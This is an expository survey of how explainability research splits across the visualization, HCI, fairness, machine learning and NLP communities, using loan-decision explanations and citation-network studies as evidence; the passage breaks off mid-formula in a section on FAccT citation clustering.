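# How interpretability research divides between visualization, human-computer interaction and machine learning

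## The research communities that study how AI models work

Explainability research, often called explainable AI (XAI), is the study of how to make the behaviour or internals of artificial intelligence (AI) models understandable to people. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a finished neural network follows. Engineers specify how the network should learn from data, and the result is far too large to read. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, as Gilpin, Bau and colleagues noted in *Explaining Explanations* (2018).

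Several research communities study how AI models work, with separate conferences and different ideas of what counts as a finding. Gilpin and colleagues described the work as scattered across disciplines. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, went further and described a "critical divide" between two groups that study the same language models. Credit decisions are a good test case for how deep such divisions are, because researchers of every kind have tried to explain how these decisions are made.

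### A rejected loan application

When a bank's model rejects a loan application in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require the bank to give the applicant the "principal reasons" in a letter called an adverse action notice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) explains that the bank may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The rules require the reasons to be clear and well supported, but give little guidance on how to find them.

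Visualization researchers would build the applicant a tool. Their main conference is VIS, the IEEE conference on visualization and visual analytics, which publishes its full papers in a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*. Visual analytics means software that joins computation to interactive graphics, so that a person can explore a dataset or a model by filtering, comparing and altering what is on the screen. Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, built such a system around counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision: an income of $40,000 instead of $30,000, say. The software searches for a set of altered applications that makes this sum as small as possible:

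L = L_valid + λ₁L_dist + λ₂L_div

L_valid is high while the model still rejects the altered applications, L_dist grows as they get further from the real application, and L_div falls as they become less alike. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these terms. Applicants can lock anything they can't change and search again.

A developer can also use the same system to examine whole groups. In an example using German credit records, Cheng and colleagues compared well-off men with women of the same profile. The model rated all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women good risks, so the approval rates were nearly equal. But when the software generated counterfactuals by varying the loan amount, it found bad ratings for the men only above 10,000 marks and some for the women below 6,000.

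The developer in that example is invented. The other evidence for the system comes from two more invented scenarios and interviews with three medical students, who tried it on diabetes data. No loan officer or applicant took part. VIS does not require a particular kind of evidence. Its 2026 call for submissions (IEEE VIS, *Papers*) tells authors that reviewers will judge quality, novelty, potential impact and how well the evidence supports the findings. The system is not unusual at VIS. *ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar one for home-equity credit, and *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023) counted 143 closely related papers in the leading visualization venues. Such systems are mostly intended for data analysts and specialists in fields such as medicine, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*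 (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020).

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) would start from the applicant. Their main venue is CHI, a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They usually run user studies, in which people use or judge an explanation and the researchers record what happens. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) has a typical design. Participants read about a person who was denied a loan. The researchers tell some participants that a human made the decision and others that a machine did, and give each one of four styles of explanation. Participants then rate how understandable the explanation is, how fair the procedure and the information are, and how much they trust the decision-maker.

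Other studies recruit professionals. For *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), eight loan officers and nine data scientists each spent an hour with an interface for checking fairness. The models in such work can be quite simple. For example, *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) trained a basic statistical model on Lending Club records to create realistic scenarios, such as a rejected customer with an income of $30,000 whom the model would have approved with an income above $42,000.

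A known weakness of trust and fairness ratings is that an explanation can please its readers even when it is wrong about the model. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that relying on human judgement may lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

At FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, the applicant's question becomes whether the lender treats groups of people differently, and who is responsible if it does. The intended readers include regulators and the people affected. One accepted kind of result is an audit, in which researchers give a system chosen inputs and examine its outputs, without needing to know its design. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audits language models that judged real US mortgage applications without being told anyone's race. Some models decided differently for applicants from minority neighbourhoods.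 Mistral's decisions showed almost no gap, but it gave those applicants more reasons for denial, and different ones. Instructions to avoid bias sometimes made matters worse and put more of these applicants into the category "Other", which is hard to contest. This community also accepts legal and conceptual arguments as results. *The Hidden Assumptions* compares counterfactual explanations with the law's "principal reasons", and warns that a formula for the legal term would give it a precision it lacks.

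The large machine learning conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (together, the ML venues), mostly reward new methods. For the loan, the method would probably be feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The well-known method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to those outputs. The weights in the formula are the scores. Shapley methods, which are based on game theory, add the applicant's details one at a time, measure how far each moves the model's output, and average over every possible order. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies this to declined applications. An applicant might see the scores as a bar chart like the one in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021),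 with green bars for details that raised the chance of approval, red bars for details that lowered it, and longer bars for stronger influence.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from the ML venues. Most of the papers (77%) proposed a new method. The most common check was for faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes, while user studies were rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that such papers often don't specify who the explanation is for.

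### Looking inside the network

These answers all relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a neural network through its internal computations. The term also names a research community, and "mechanistic" is used in at least four senses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require researchers to deal with the model's internal parts and to support causal claims by intervening on those parts. An accepted result therefore describes a mechanism, ideally with an experiment that confirms it. The readers are mainly other researchers and model developers, and the work appears at ML venues, at specialised workshops, on company research blogs and in online forums. Much of it is alignment-motivated, meaning that it mainly aims to find out whether advanced AI systems are safe and do what people intend.

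Natural language processing (NLP) interpretability is the older academic study of the internals of language models. Its researchers publish mainly at computational linguistics venues such as the ACL conferences and their BlackboxNLP workshop. Mechanistic interpretability began with image models and turned to language models in 2021, using many of the same methods. Many of its members came from outside the field because they were concerned about the risks of AI.

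Both groups work with activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a network processes an input. In probing, researchers record the activations for many inputs and train a small classifier to predict some property from them. NLP researchers used probes to look for grammar. A lender could use one to test whether the middle layers of a loan model carry information about an applicant's race. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

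To find out whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations. They can delete a component's contribution (ablation), copy activations from one run of the model into another (patching), or add a chosen vector to push the model in some direction (steering). Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used steering on mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of White Americans, and had Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, approve or deny each one. Approval rates matched. Inside the model the two versions drifted apart, and the average difference between their activations grew from layer to layer almost to the end. Tripathy and Buckmann then added that average difference, μ, to the activations h of single applications:

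h′ = h + αμ

In the sensitive middle layers, pushing applications with White-associated names towards the Black average reversed nearly all decisions. The opposite push had much less effect. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the opposite push had the larger effect.

The doses were large, with α between 5 and 40. The reversals show that the hidden information can change a decision, but not that it does so when the model runs undisturbed, and the equal approval rates suggest that it normally does not. The danger is that the bias is easy to bring out. Tripathy and Buckmann also produced biased decisions either by rewording the instructions or by retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters.

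Their last step, tracing the difference to identifiable parts of the model, failed. The tool they used was the sparse autoencoder. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few active "features" drawn from a very long list. In the basic version it computes feature strengths f from x, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f, and adjusts itself during training to keep this quantity low:

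‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The right-hand term penalises the total strength of the active features, which drives most features to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "missed payments". The method needs no labelled data and can extract millions of features from a large model, though Barez and colleagues caution that many of them may have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

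### Three meanings of fragmentation

People who call explainability research fragmented may mean that its communities do not cite each other. Citations are easy to count, but a missing one is hard to interpret, since researchers may not know the other work or may have no use for it. The loan literature does link the communities. Cheng and colleagues adapted their search procedure from DiCE, an existing method for generating counterfactuals, and cited a CHI paper on how people judge the justice of automated decisions. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of visualization research, covers Distill, the online journal where the term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared two years later. The communities also have regular places to meet, such as the workshop on visualization for AI explainability, whose eighth edition is listed in IEEE VIS's *Accepted Workshops* for 2025.

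Another complaint is that the communities use different terms and standards. Mohseni and colleagues use "interpretable" AI to mean a model simple enough to understand directly, and "explainable" AI to mean a complex model that comes with explanations. By these definitions, mechanistic interpretability falls under "explainable" AI because it studies some of the most complex models. Gilpin and colleagues define the terms differently. They call a description interpretable if people can understand it, and explainable only if it is also complete.

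Researchers apply different standards even when they use the same word, such as "faithfulness". Suppose a model rejects anyone who has a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the income passes one published test of faithfulness, sufficiency, because the model still rejects the applicant when everything except the income is blanked out. It fails another, comprehensiveness, because the missed payment still leads to a rejection when the income is blanked out. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Researchers who read one another closely can still disagree in this way, so differing standards are weak evidence that research communities are isolated from one another.

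The third criticism is that communities repeat each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected public complaints from NLP researchers that newcomers were reinventing probing and other established tools. Communities can repeat work without disagreeing over terms, and finding the repetition requires comparing their methods, not just counting citations.

Specialisation alone does no harm. A lawyer who studies adverse action notices doesn't need to train a sparse autoencoder, and repeating an experiment is useful when it confirms an old finding on a new model. Critics therefore need to show what harm the divisions between fields cause. A citation gap matters if authors rely on a method after a neighbouring field has exposed its flaws, and duplicated work matters if it takes years or repeats a mistake that others had corrected. Differing standards could also do harm. A lender who checked explanations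 only for sufficiency could send a rejected loan applicant a notice that mentions income but omits a missed payment. If the missed payment was a principal reason for the rejection, Regulation B forbids that omission, and an applicant who then found a better-paid job would be rejected again.

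## Citation maps of the explainability literature

Reference lists are the most obvious place to check whether research communities ignore each other. A citation network treats papers as points and citations as links, and a citation map shows which papers form groups. Three studies have mapped explainability research as a whole. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, described the work in machine learning and HCI as relatively isolated. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, described the field as increasingly multidisciplinary. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, found that the isolated areas were mainly applications and narrow technical topics. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the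 studies chose different papers and grouped them differently.

### How researchers make a citation map

To build a citation map, researchers first choose which papers to include. A keyword search is quick, but it finds only papers that use the expected words, and communities differ in their vocabulary. HCI researchers, for instance, wrote for years about "intelligible" and "scrutable" systems. Experts can add papers by hand, but the map then reflects their own view of the field. Researchers can also follow references outward from the papers they already have. This works well within a connected literature, but it tends to miss groups that no paper in the starting set cites, and a study of isolation needs to find those groups.

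Next, the makers of a citation map decide what counts as a link between papers. The simplest link is a direct citation. Co-citation links two papers when later papers cite both, so a survey that cites both LIME and a CHI study of trust links the two, even if neither cites the other. Bibliographic coupling links papers that share references. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons of these methods. In those comparisons, coupling gave a more accurate picture of current research than co-citation, and direct citation classified large literatures most accurately. Co-citation links also take time to build up because they depend on later papers.

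To find clusters, a program searches for groups of papers with many links inside them and few between them. A common score for the result is modularity:

Q = Σ [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

The sum runs over all clusters, where m is the number of links in the whole network, L_c is the number of links inside cluster c, and d_c is the number of link ends that belong to papers in c. The left-hand term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The right-hand term is the share expected there if the links were reconnected at random while every paper kept the same number of links. In a network of 100 links and two clusters, with 45 links inside each and 10 between them, each cluster has 100 of the 200 link ends, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. A score of 0 means no more clustering than chance would produce. The score approaches 1 when a network has many clusters with hardly any links between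 them.

The clusters can vary between runs because common clustering programs process the papers in random order. When Aria and colleagues repeatedly clustered 3,488 explainability articles by their shared references, the agreement between single runs was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Finally, someone has to name the clusters, by reading each cluster's main papers or listing its most typical words. Word lists can produce odd names. One cluster in the same study is named "ovarian cancer; advanced ovarian; exposure", although its main references also include methods for explaining tree-based models. Clusters can also cut across conferences, since CHI and NeurIPS authors who draw on the same work can land in one cluster, and a single conference's papers can be spread over many.

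### The 2018 map of explainable systems

Abdul and colleagues made their map to set a research agenda for HCI. They picked 104 papers that they considered formative and added 261 from Scopus, a large bibliographic database, by searching for keywords such as "intelligible", "interpretable", "scrutable" and "black box". After removing irrelevant papers, such as those on self-explanation in education, they had 289 core papers. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cite them. A layout program moved two core papers closer together when many later papers cited both.

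Abdul and colleagues marked 28 clusters, mostly by eye, and sorted them into nine communities. Four covered early AI, intelligent systems and their interfaces, sensors and smart environments, and interaction design. The other five covered interpretable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and accountability, causality, the psychology of explanation, and education. Recommender systems, intelligent agents and context-aware devices, which HCI researchers had studied for years, were close together on the map. Recent work on algorithmic fairness and interpretable classifiers was separate from them and developing mostly independently. Visual analytics appeared mainly as one method of interpretable machine learning, and visualization had no community of its own.

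The map also placed older methods for explaining classifiers closer to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s than to the new cluster on interpretable machine learning. Abdul and colleagues suggested that the new researchers might be using different techniques that make the old ones obsolete, working on very different problems, or neglecting earlier work. Only neglect would be a fault, but the map would look the same in all three cases.

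To learn more about the reasons, they collected 6,597 abstracts of citing papers and 10,891 paragraphs in which those papers mention a core paper, then ran a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Researchers on intelligent systems and smart environments strongly emphasized testing with real users, while researchers on fairness and interpretable machine learning appeared to test mainly on commonly available datasets. This suggests that the groups differed in their standards of evidence as well as in what they read.

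Abdul and colleagues used an automatic method to check the clusters they had drawn by eye. It found 33 clusters, largely consistent with theirs. The modularity was 0.707, which means the share of links inside clusters was about 71 percentage points higher than expected by chance. By the formula above, chance alone would put at least 3% of links inside 33 clusters, so at least 74% of the links were inside clusters and at most 26% ran between them.

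The modularity score is high partly because of how the network was designed. A later paper that cites only one core paper always ends up in that paper's cluster, so its link always counts as internal. If every later paper cited exactly one core paper, the network would consist of 289 separate stars, each made up of a core paper and the papers citing it. With stars of equal size, modularity would be 0.997, whatever the authors had read. The score supports the claim that the literature has clusters, but it is weak evidence about how isolated any two of them are. The finding about fairness and interpretable classifiers depends mainly on their position in the picture.

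Abdul and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-picked papers are another weakness. They had included papers on software tutorials and animation on a hunch, and took their position far from the centre of the map as a sign that the method is robust. This does show that choosing a paper by hand doesn't force it into the middle, but it can't reveal a community that both the experts and the keywords missed.

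The map's data are also old, dating from about the start of 2018, just before the first FAccT conference. The papers on fairness and interpretable classifiers were among the newest on the map, so there had been little time for later papers to cite them together with older HCI work. That alone could explain some of the distance between the two groups.

### Citations between disciplines

Jacovi built a larger and more systematic collection, called XAI-Scholar. He first searched for papers with at least two keyword matches in the title and abstract, using a list that included "explainability", "interpretability", "feature attribution", "saliency" and "counterfactual explanation". This gave 3,101 papers, and 99 of a random sample of 100 were relevant. Existing reading lists added 766. Jacovi then looked through the 2,000 works that these papers cited most and added 648 by hand. Repeated searches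 through references and citations added 709 more. After he removed 25 errors, 5,199 papers remained.

Jacovi took each paper's field of study from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. He assigned each author the field of most of their papers and counted a paper as a cross-field collaboration if its authors had different fields. Such papers made up a growing share of the collection, if 2016 is treated as an outlier. Citations between fields also increased. Growth outside computer science was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and medicine grew exponentially. A field can therefore become more multidisciplinary because doctors adopt its methods, even if its machine learning and HCI researchers read each other no more than before.

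Explainability papers in computer science cited those in psychology and mathematics more often than the reverse. Computer science and engineering cited each other about equally. Most other fields, including medicine, cited computer science far more than it cited them. These figures suggest that computer scientists take ideas from psychology and supply methods to medicine.

Researchers may cite another discipline after reading very little of it. In the collection, 44.4% of computer science papers' citations to law went to one article, "Accountable Algorithms". The next two titles received 7.4% each, and several others received 3.7% or 1.9%. The smallest total consistent with these percentages is 54 citations, with 24 to the leading article. In philosophy, the ten most cited works together received 32% of the citations. Jacovi found that law was the most concentrated of the fields that computer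 science cited, but with so few citations, a handful of additional papers could change that result.

More errors come from the field labels. One of the ten most cited "law" titles is a journal's name, "THE UNIVERSITY OF CHICAGO LAW REVIEW". The ten "psychology" papers that computer scientists cited most include "A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" and "When Explanations Lie: Why Many Modified BP Attributions Fail", which are both about feature attribution, not psychology. The leading "mathematics" papers include one on measuring which concepts a neural network uses and one on tracing a prediction back to training data. Some of the apparent borrowing from psychology and mathematics is therefore machine learning papers citing other machine learning papers. Jacovi warns that the data are noisy, and the published tables don't show how much these errors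 affect the totals.

The label "computer science" is the main obstacle to seeing the divisions among VIS, CHI and the ML venues, because it covers all of them. When Cheng and colleagues cite a CHI paper in their visualization work, for example, XAI-Scholar would normally count that as computer science citing computer science. The result would be the same if visualization researchers had cited a NeurIPS paper in place of every CHI paper. Jacovi's evidence of growing exchange between disciplines therefore doesn't contradict the separation that Abdul and colleagues saw inside computing.

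The two-keyword rule also favours some communities over others. An abstract that mentions "interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" but no other listed keyword fails the rule, because only "interpretability" is on the list. Jacovi notes that the collection leans towards computer science, influential papers and papers that use the expected terms. The collection closed in December 2022, before most of the work on sparse autoencoders in language models.

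### Isolated areas and knowledge gaps

Cunningham and Greene grouped papers by their citations rather than by field labels. They started from XAI-Scholar and added every paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one paper in it. This brought in older work that never used the word "explainable". The network had 306,668 citations among 20,604 papers published between 1889 and 2023. For each year, they clustered all the papers published up to then and matched the clusters to the previous year's by the papers they shared. This gave 435 research areas, of which 163 dissolved before 2023. The median area had 50 papers.

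They measured the traffic from area i to area j by the interaction probability:

p_ij = (citations from papers in i to papers in j) / (papers in i × papers in j)

The denominator is the number of citations there would be if every paper in i cited every paper in j. If a group of 100 papers makes 100 citations to a group of 50, the possible number is 100 × 50 = 5,000, so the interaction probability is 2%. That could mean that 20 papers each cite the same five papers, or that all 100 cite one famous paper and none of the other 49. Citations from computer science to law come close to the second pattern.

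The measure corrects for the size of the groups, but it can overcorrect and make large areas seem isolated just because they are large. Authors don't write longer reference lists when a neighbouring area grows. If the second group had 500 papers and still received 100 citations, the interaction probability would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

This matters for the "knowledge silos", the areas with the lowest total interaction probability with all other areas. Cunningham and Greene left out areas of ten or fewer papers and listed the five most isolated in 2023:

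| Research area, from its typical words | Papers | Other areas linked to it by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection and classification | 255 | 188 |
| Feature interactions and predicting clicks | 33 | 62 |
| Soil, water and nitrous oxide emissions | 107 | 128 |
| Covid-19, pneumonia and X-ray images | 296 | 165 |
| Clinical prediction models and survival | 65 | 67 |

Four of the five areas are larger than the median, and the Covid-19 area is close in size to the largest in the network, which had 320 papers. The Covid-19 area had citation links with 165 other areas, and only 272 areas survived to 2023. An "isolated" area here has links, but few for its size. The way the papers were chosen also contributes to this isolation. A soil scientist's references to other soil science mostly fall outside a network built around explainability, so an application at the network's edge will have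 few links inside it.

Neither HCI nor visualization is on the list. Cunningham and Greene connect isolation with poor results, citing a review that found methodological flaws made every system it examined for detecting Covid-19 in chest images unfit for clinical use. But they don't compare the rate of such flaws in isolated and well-connected areas, so the connection is a plausible guess.

Low traffic between two areas is normal if they have nothing in common. To find pairs that should cite each other more, Cunningham and Greene predicted each interaction probability from two numbers. One was the average similarity s_ij between the texts of the papers in the two areas, which they calculated with a language model trained on scientific articles. The other, n_ij, measured how far the two areas had similar citation links with the rest of the network. They used a gamma regression, a method for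 positive quantities that are mostly small with a few large values. In the software that they used, it has this form:

log p̂_ij = β₀ + β₁s_ij + β₂n_ij

The program fits the three β values to the data, and p̂_ij is the predicted probability. A knowledge gap is a pair of areas for which p̂_ij − p_ij is large, meaning that they cite each other much less than the model predicts. A gamma distribution covers only numbers above zero, so the model can't include a pair with no citations, which would be the widest possible gap.

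The largest gaps overall were in contrastive explanations, counterfactual explanations, medical image analysis, and visualization. Some gaps separated methods from their possible uses, as with counterfactual explanations and several areas of computer vision. Others separated groups working on nearly the same topic, such as medical images.

Visualization thus exchanged a fair number of citations with other areas overall, but fewer than its content would predict. The five largest gaps were with research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), fine-grained image recognition, machine translation, comprehensible classifiers and fuzzy logic. Some of these gaps may arise because visualization researchers build tools for many kinds of models, so their papers share vocabulary with many areas. A paper about a tool for inspecting translation models will resemble papers on translation,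 but researchers who build translation models may have no use for the tool. The gap with comprehensible classifiers is harder to justify, since both groups want people to understand models.

Cunningham and Greene also found that current areas made only limited use of the psychology, statistics and older computer science that had been central to the field between 2000 and 2010. Papers on hate speech and gender bias cited this older work less than papers on the similar subjects of discrimination and fairness did.

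The newest map, by Aria and colleagues, agrees on the role of applications. They clustered their articles twice, once by shared references and once by shared keywords. Across random pairs of articles, the two measures of similarity had a correlation of only 0.04, so shared references are almost no guide to whether two papers have the same subject. Many applications drew on a few technical foundations. For example, papers that relied on Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision, covered brain scans, plant diseases and other subjects. The conceptual literature about the nature of explanation mostly stayed within its own topics. However, the search covered only journal articles with "explainable AI" or a similar term in the title. It therefore excluded conference papers from CHI, FAccT and the ML venues, but could include papers that VIS publishes through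 its journal.

### Base rates

Raw citation counts are misleading because venues differ in size. For example, a small venue might publish 3% of all explainability papers and receive 1% of the field's references. If authors chose what to cite at random, it would receive 3%, so it gets a third of the references expected for its size. If it published only 0.5% of the papers, the same 1% would be twice the expected share. A large venue with 60% of the papers and 59% of the references would look 59 times as influential as the small one, even though it receives slightly fewer references than expected by chance.

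The base rate can also change over time. In *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, Chen (2023) collected the citations to papers from CHI and two other leading HCI conferences between 2010 and 2020. The ratio of citations from outside HCI to citations from inside it fell, even when Chen counted only the first five years after a paper's publication. As Chen notes, this may reflect faster growth of HCI venues rather than a loss of influence on other fields. For example, if yearly citations from outside rise from 100 to 150 while those from inside rise from 100 to 300, the ratio halves even though outsiders cite HCI more. Chen's list of HCI venues leaves out VIS, so a visualization paper that cites CHI counts as a citation from outside HCI.

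*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a network of 185,384 papers built around the two main NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Most citations to papers on interpretability and analysis came from papers on other subjects. This is evidence that interpretability researchers in NLP do not write only for each other, but most NLP papers are on other subjects, so most citations would come from outside even if references were chosen at random. Mosbach and colleagues note that interpretability does not stand out from other NLP topics in this respect. Better evidence is that interpretability papers were unusually likely to lie on the shortest citation paths between other papers. Only large language models ranked higher on this measure among the topics compared.

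### Work that the databases miss

The number of citations found among a set of papers depends on the data source. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) surveyed 181 works on extracting insights from tables and counted the citations among them in three ways. Reading the reference lists from the PDF files gave 959 links. Semantic Scholar gave 809, and OpenAlex, a free database that many studies of science use, gave 109. A researcher who used only OpenAlex would have concluded that these works rarely cite each other.

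Scopus often records the same cited work under several spellings, which a program then counts as different works. When Aria and colleagues merged these variants in their explainability collection, the number of clusters fell from 30 to 22, and agreement between the old and new clusters was only 0.09, close to chance. In a second collection, on disinformation, OpenAlex had no references for 28% of the works.

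Gaps of this kind probably affect some explainability communities more than others, which would bias comparisons between them. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, assembled about 13,000 studies of mechanistic interpretability. Its developers began with papers from OpenAlex but had to add research blogs separately, mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire, because academic databases do not index them. They also found that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms, so keyword searches miss related studies. In addition, much alignment-motivated work appears on internet forums.

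A citation map that omits these posts and web articles loses links in both directions. If a blog post cites twenty NLP papers, none of those citations is counted, and when an NLP paper cites the post, the database may drop the reference. This could exaggerate the measured distance if bloggers often cite academic work, or understate it if they ignore that work, since the map would then omit the posts and articles that show the separation most clearly.

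### The missing table of venues

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a table of citations between explainability papers at VIS, CHI, FAccT, the ML venues and the NLP conferences. Such a table, with each count divided by the number that base rates predict, would be the most direct evidence of how the research divides. Researchers have studied the citation records of VIS and FAccT separately. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) traces which subjects user studies of explanations draw on and which subjects cite them, but it groups papers by topic, not by venue.

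The closest thing to a citation map of explainability research is a table covering AI research in general. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,559 papers from NLP conferences, computer vision conferences and NeurIPS, and compared the citations among them with the number expected if authors cited papers at random. For 2022 to 2024, each group cited itself about twice as often as expected. NeurIPS papers cited vision papers at 0.65 times the expected rate and NLP papers at 0.38 times. Vision papers cited NeurIPS papers at 1.12 times the expected rate but NLP papers at only 0.11 times, and NLP papers cited vision papers at 0.06 times.

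Muntakim and colleagues call this siloing. The numbers are also a useful baseline, because these three groups share models, training methods and often authors. Values well below 1 are evidently common between neighbouring fields in AI, so if VIS papers cited CHI papers at half the expected rate, that alone would not show an unusual division.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied shared authorship rather than citations in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, including FAccT, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but not CHI or VIS. They used keywords to sort papers and authors into AI safety and AI ethics, and classed interpretability as safety and transparency towards the people affected as ethics. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Only 5% of the papers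 accounted for over 85% of the connections between the groups.

Co-authorship is a demanding test, since researchers can use each other's work for years without writing a paper together. The camps are also less distinct than the main figure suggests, as 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, so they missed much of the alignment-motivated interpretability work that never reaches a conference.

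## Citation records of the visualization and fairness conferences

Without a table of citations among the venues, the next best evidence is a record of what one conference's papers cite and who cites them. Such records exist for VIS and FAccT, but they cover every subject at each conference, of which explainability is a small part, and they end in 2021, before most of the recent work on language models.

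### VIS from 1990 to 2021

*Thirty-Two Years of IEEE VIS* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,240 full papers from VIS, the 39,817 different papers they cite, and the 60,272 papers that cite them. Its subject labels come from OpenAlex, which assigns them automatically from a paper's title, abstract and journal. The broadest level has 19 labels, such as computer science and psychology, and the next level has subfields, such as AI and HCI. A paper can have several labels at each level.

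At the broadest level, 98.4% of VIS papers have the label computer science. The papers that VIS authors cite are more varied than the papers that cite VIS:

| Label | Papers cited by VIS | Papers citing VIS |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| Mathematics | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| Psychology | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| Medicine | 2.7% | 2.1% |

VIS therefore cites psychology more than psychology cites VIS, much like the explainability papers in Jacovi's collection. Each paper counts once here, so a psychology paper cited by a hundred VIS papers has the same weight as one cited by a single VIS paper. VIS seems fairly open to other fields compared with NLP. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and found that less than 3% of their citations went to mathematics and psychology. An index of the diversity of fields that NLP papers cite fell from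 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

In 2021, papers from outside VIS cited VIS papers 11,309 times, nearly twice as often as in 2011, and made up 84% of all citations to the conference. That share does not by itself show a wide readership, because VIS published only 170 papers in 2021 and random citing would put the outside share close to 100%. The 16% from inside amounts to about 2,150 citations, which is a lot for such a small conference. Hao and colleagues also did not collect papers from the visualization conferences EuroVis and PacificVis, so citations from these closely related conferences count as outside citations.

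The share of references in VIS papers to work outside VIS fell slightly. VIS authors may have become more inward-looking, or they may have had more VIS papers to choose from. The first conference produced 52 full papers, and by 2021 there were more than 3,000.

Hao and colleagues conclude that VIS has limited sources and limited influence, because citations move mostly among a few subfields of computer science. These include AI, HCI, computer graphics, data mining, data science, algorithms, theoretical computer science and information retrieval. VIS is narrow compared with science as a whole, but its citation links with AI and HCI are an encouraging sign that visualization researchers are not cut off from other people who study AI models, since those two fields matter most for that question.

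The labels can't show how much of this exchange concerns explainability. A VIS paper can add to the AI total by citing either LIME or an algorithm for grouping data points. The labels also don't identify venues, so a cited "HCI" paper may come from CHI, a psychology journal or an earlier year of VIS. The boundary between visualization and AI is loose too. OpenAlex's hierarchy lists "visualization" as a branch of AI, data mining and mechanical engineering, although it assigns labels at different levels separately, so a visualization paper doesn't automatically count as AI.

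Hao and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring label for each paper when they traced citation flows between subfields. This stops papers with many labels from dominating the results, but it also hides papers that connect two fields. A paper on a system like that of Cheng and colleagues, which helps people understand a model's decisions, would count as AI or HCI but not both. A few popular papers may also account for much of these flows, since the most-cited fifth of VIS papers received 60% of the citations.

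Missing papers are a smaller problem. OpenAlex had all but two of the VIS papers that Hao and colleagues looked for, whereas Scopus had citation counts for only 71 of a random sample of 100. OpenAlex and Google Scholar also ranked the papers by citations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that OpenAlex can identify the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that the counts are complete, because the ranking would stay the same if OpenAlex missed a third of every paper's citations.

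### FAccT from 2018 to 2021

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read and classified 224 papers from the conference's first four years. Fairness was a topic in 69% and transparency in 26%, and a paper could have more than one topic. Explainability was the most common subtopic of transparency. About 58 papers covered transparency, and some of those dealt with matters such as data sharing, so the conference probably published fewer than 60 explainability papers in that time.

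Laufer and colleagues then built a citation network from the FAccT papers, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. They searched it for clusters with a version of modularity that takes the direction of citations into account:

Q′ = Σ [ L_c/m − (in_c × out_c)/m² ]

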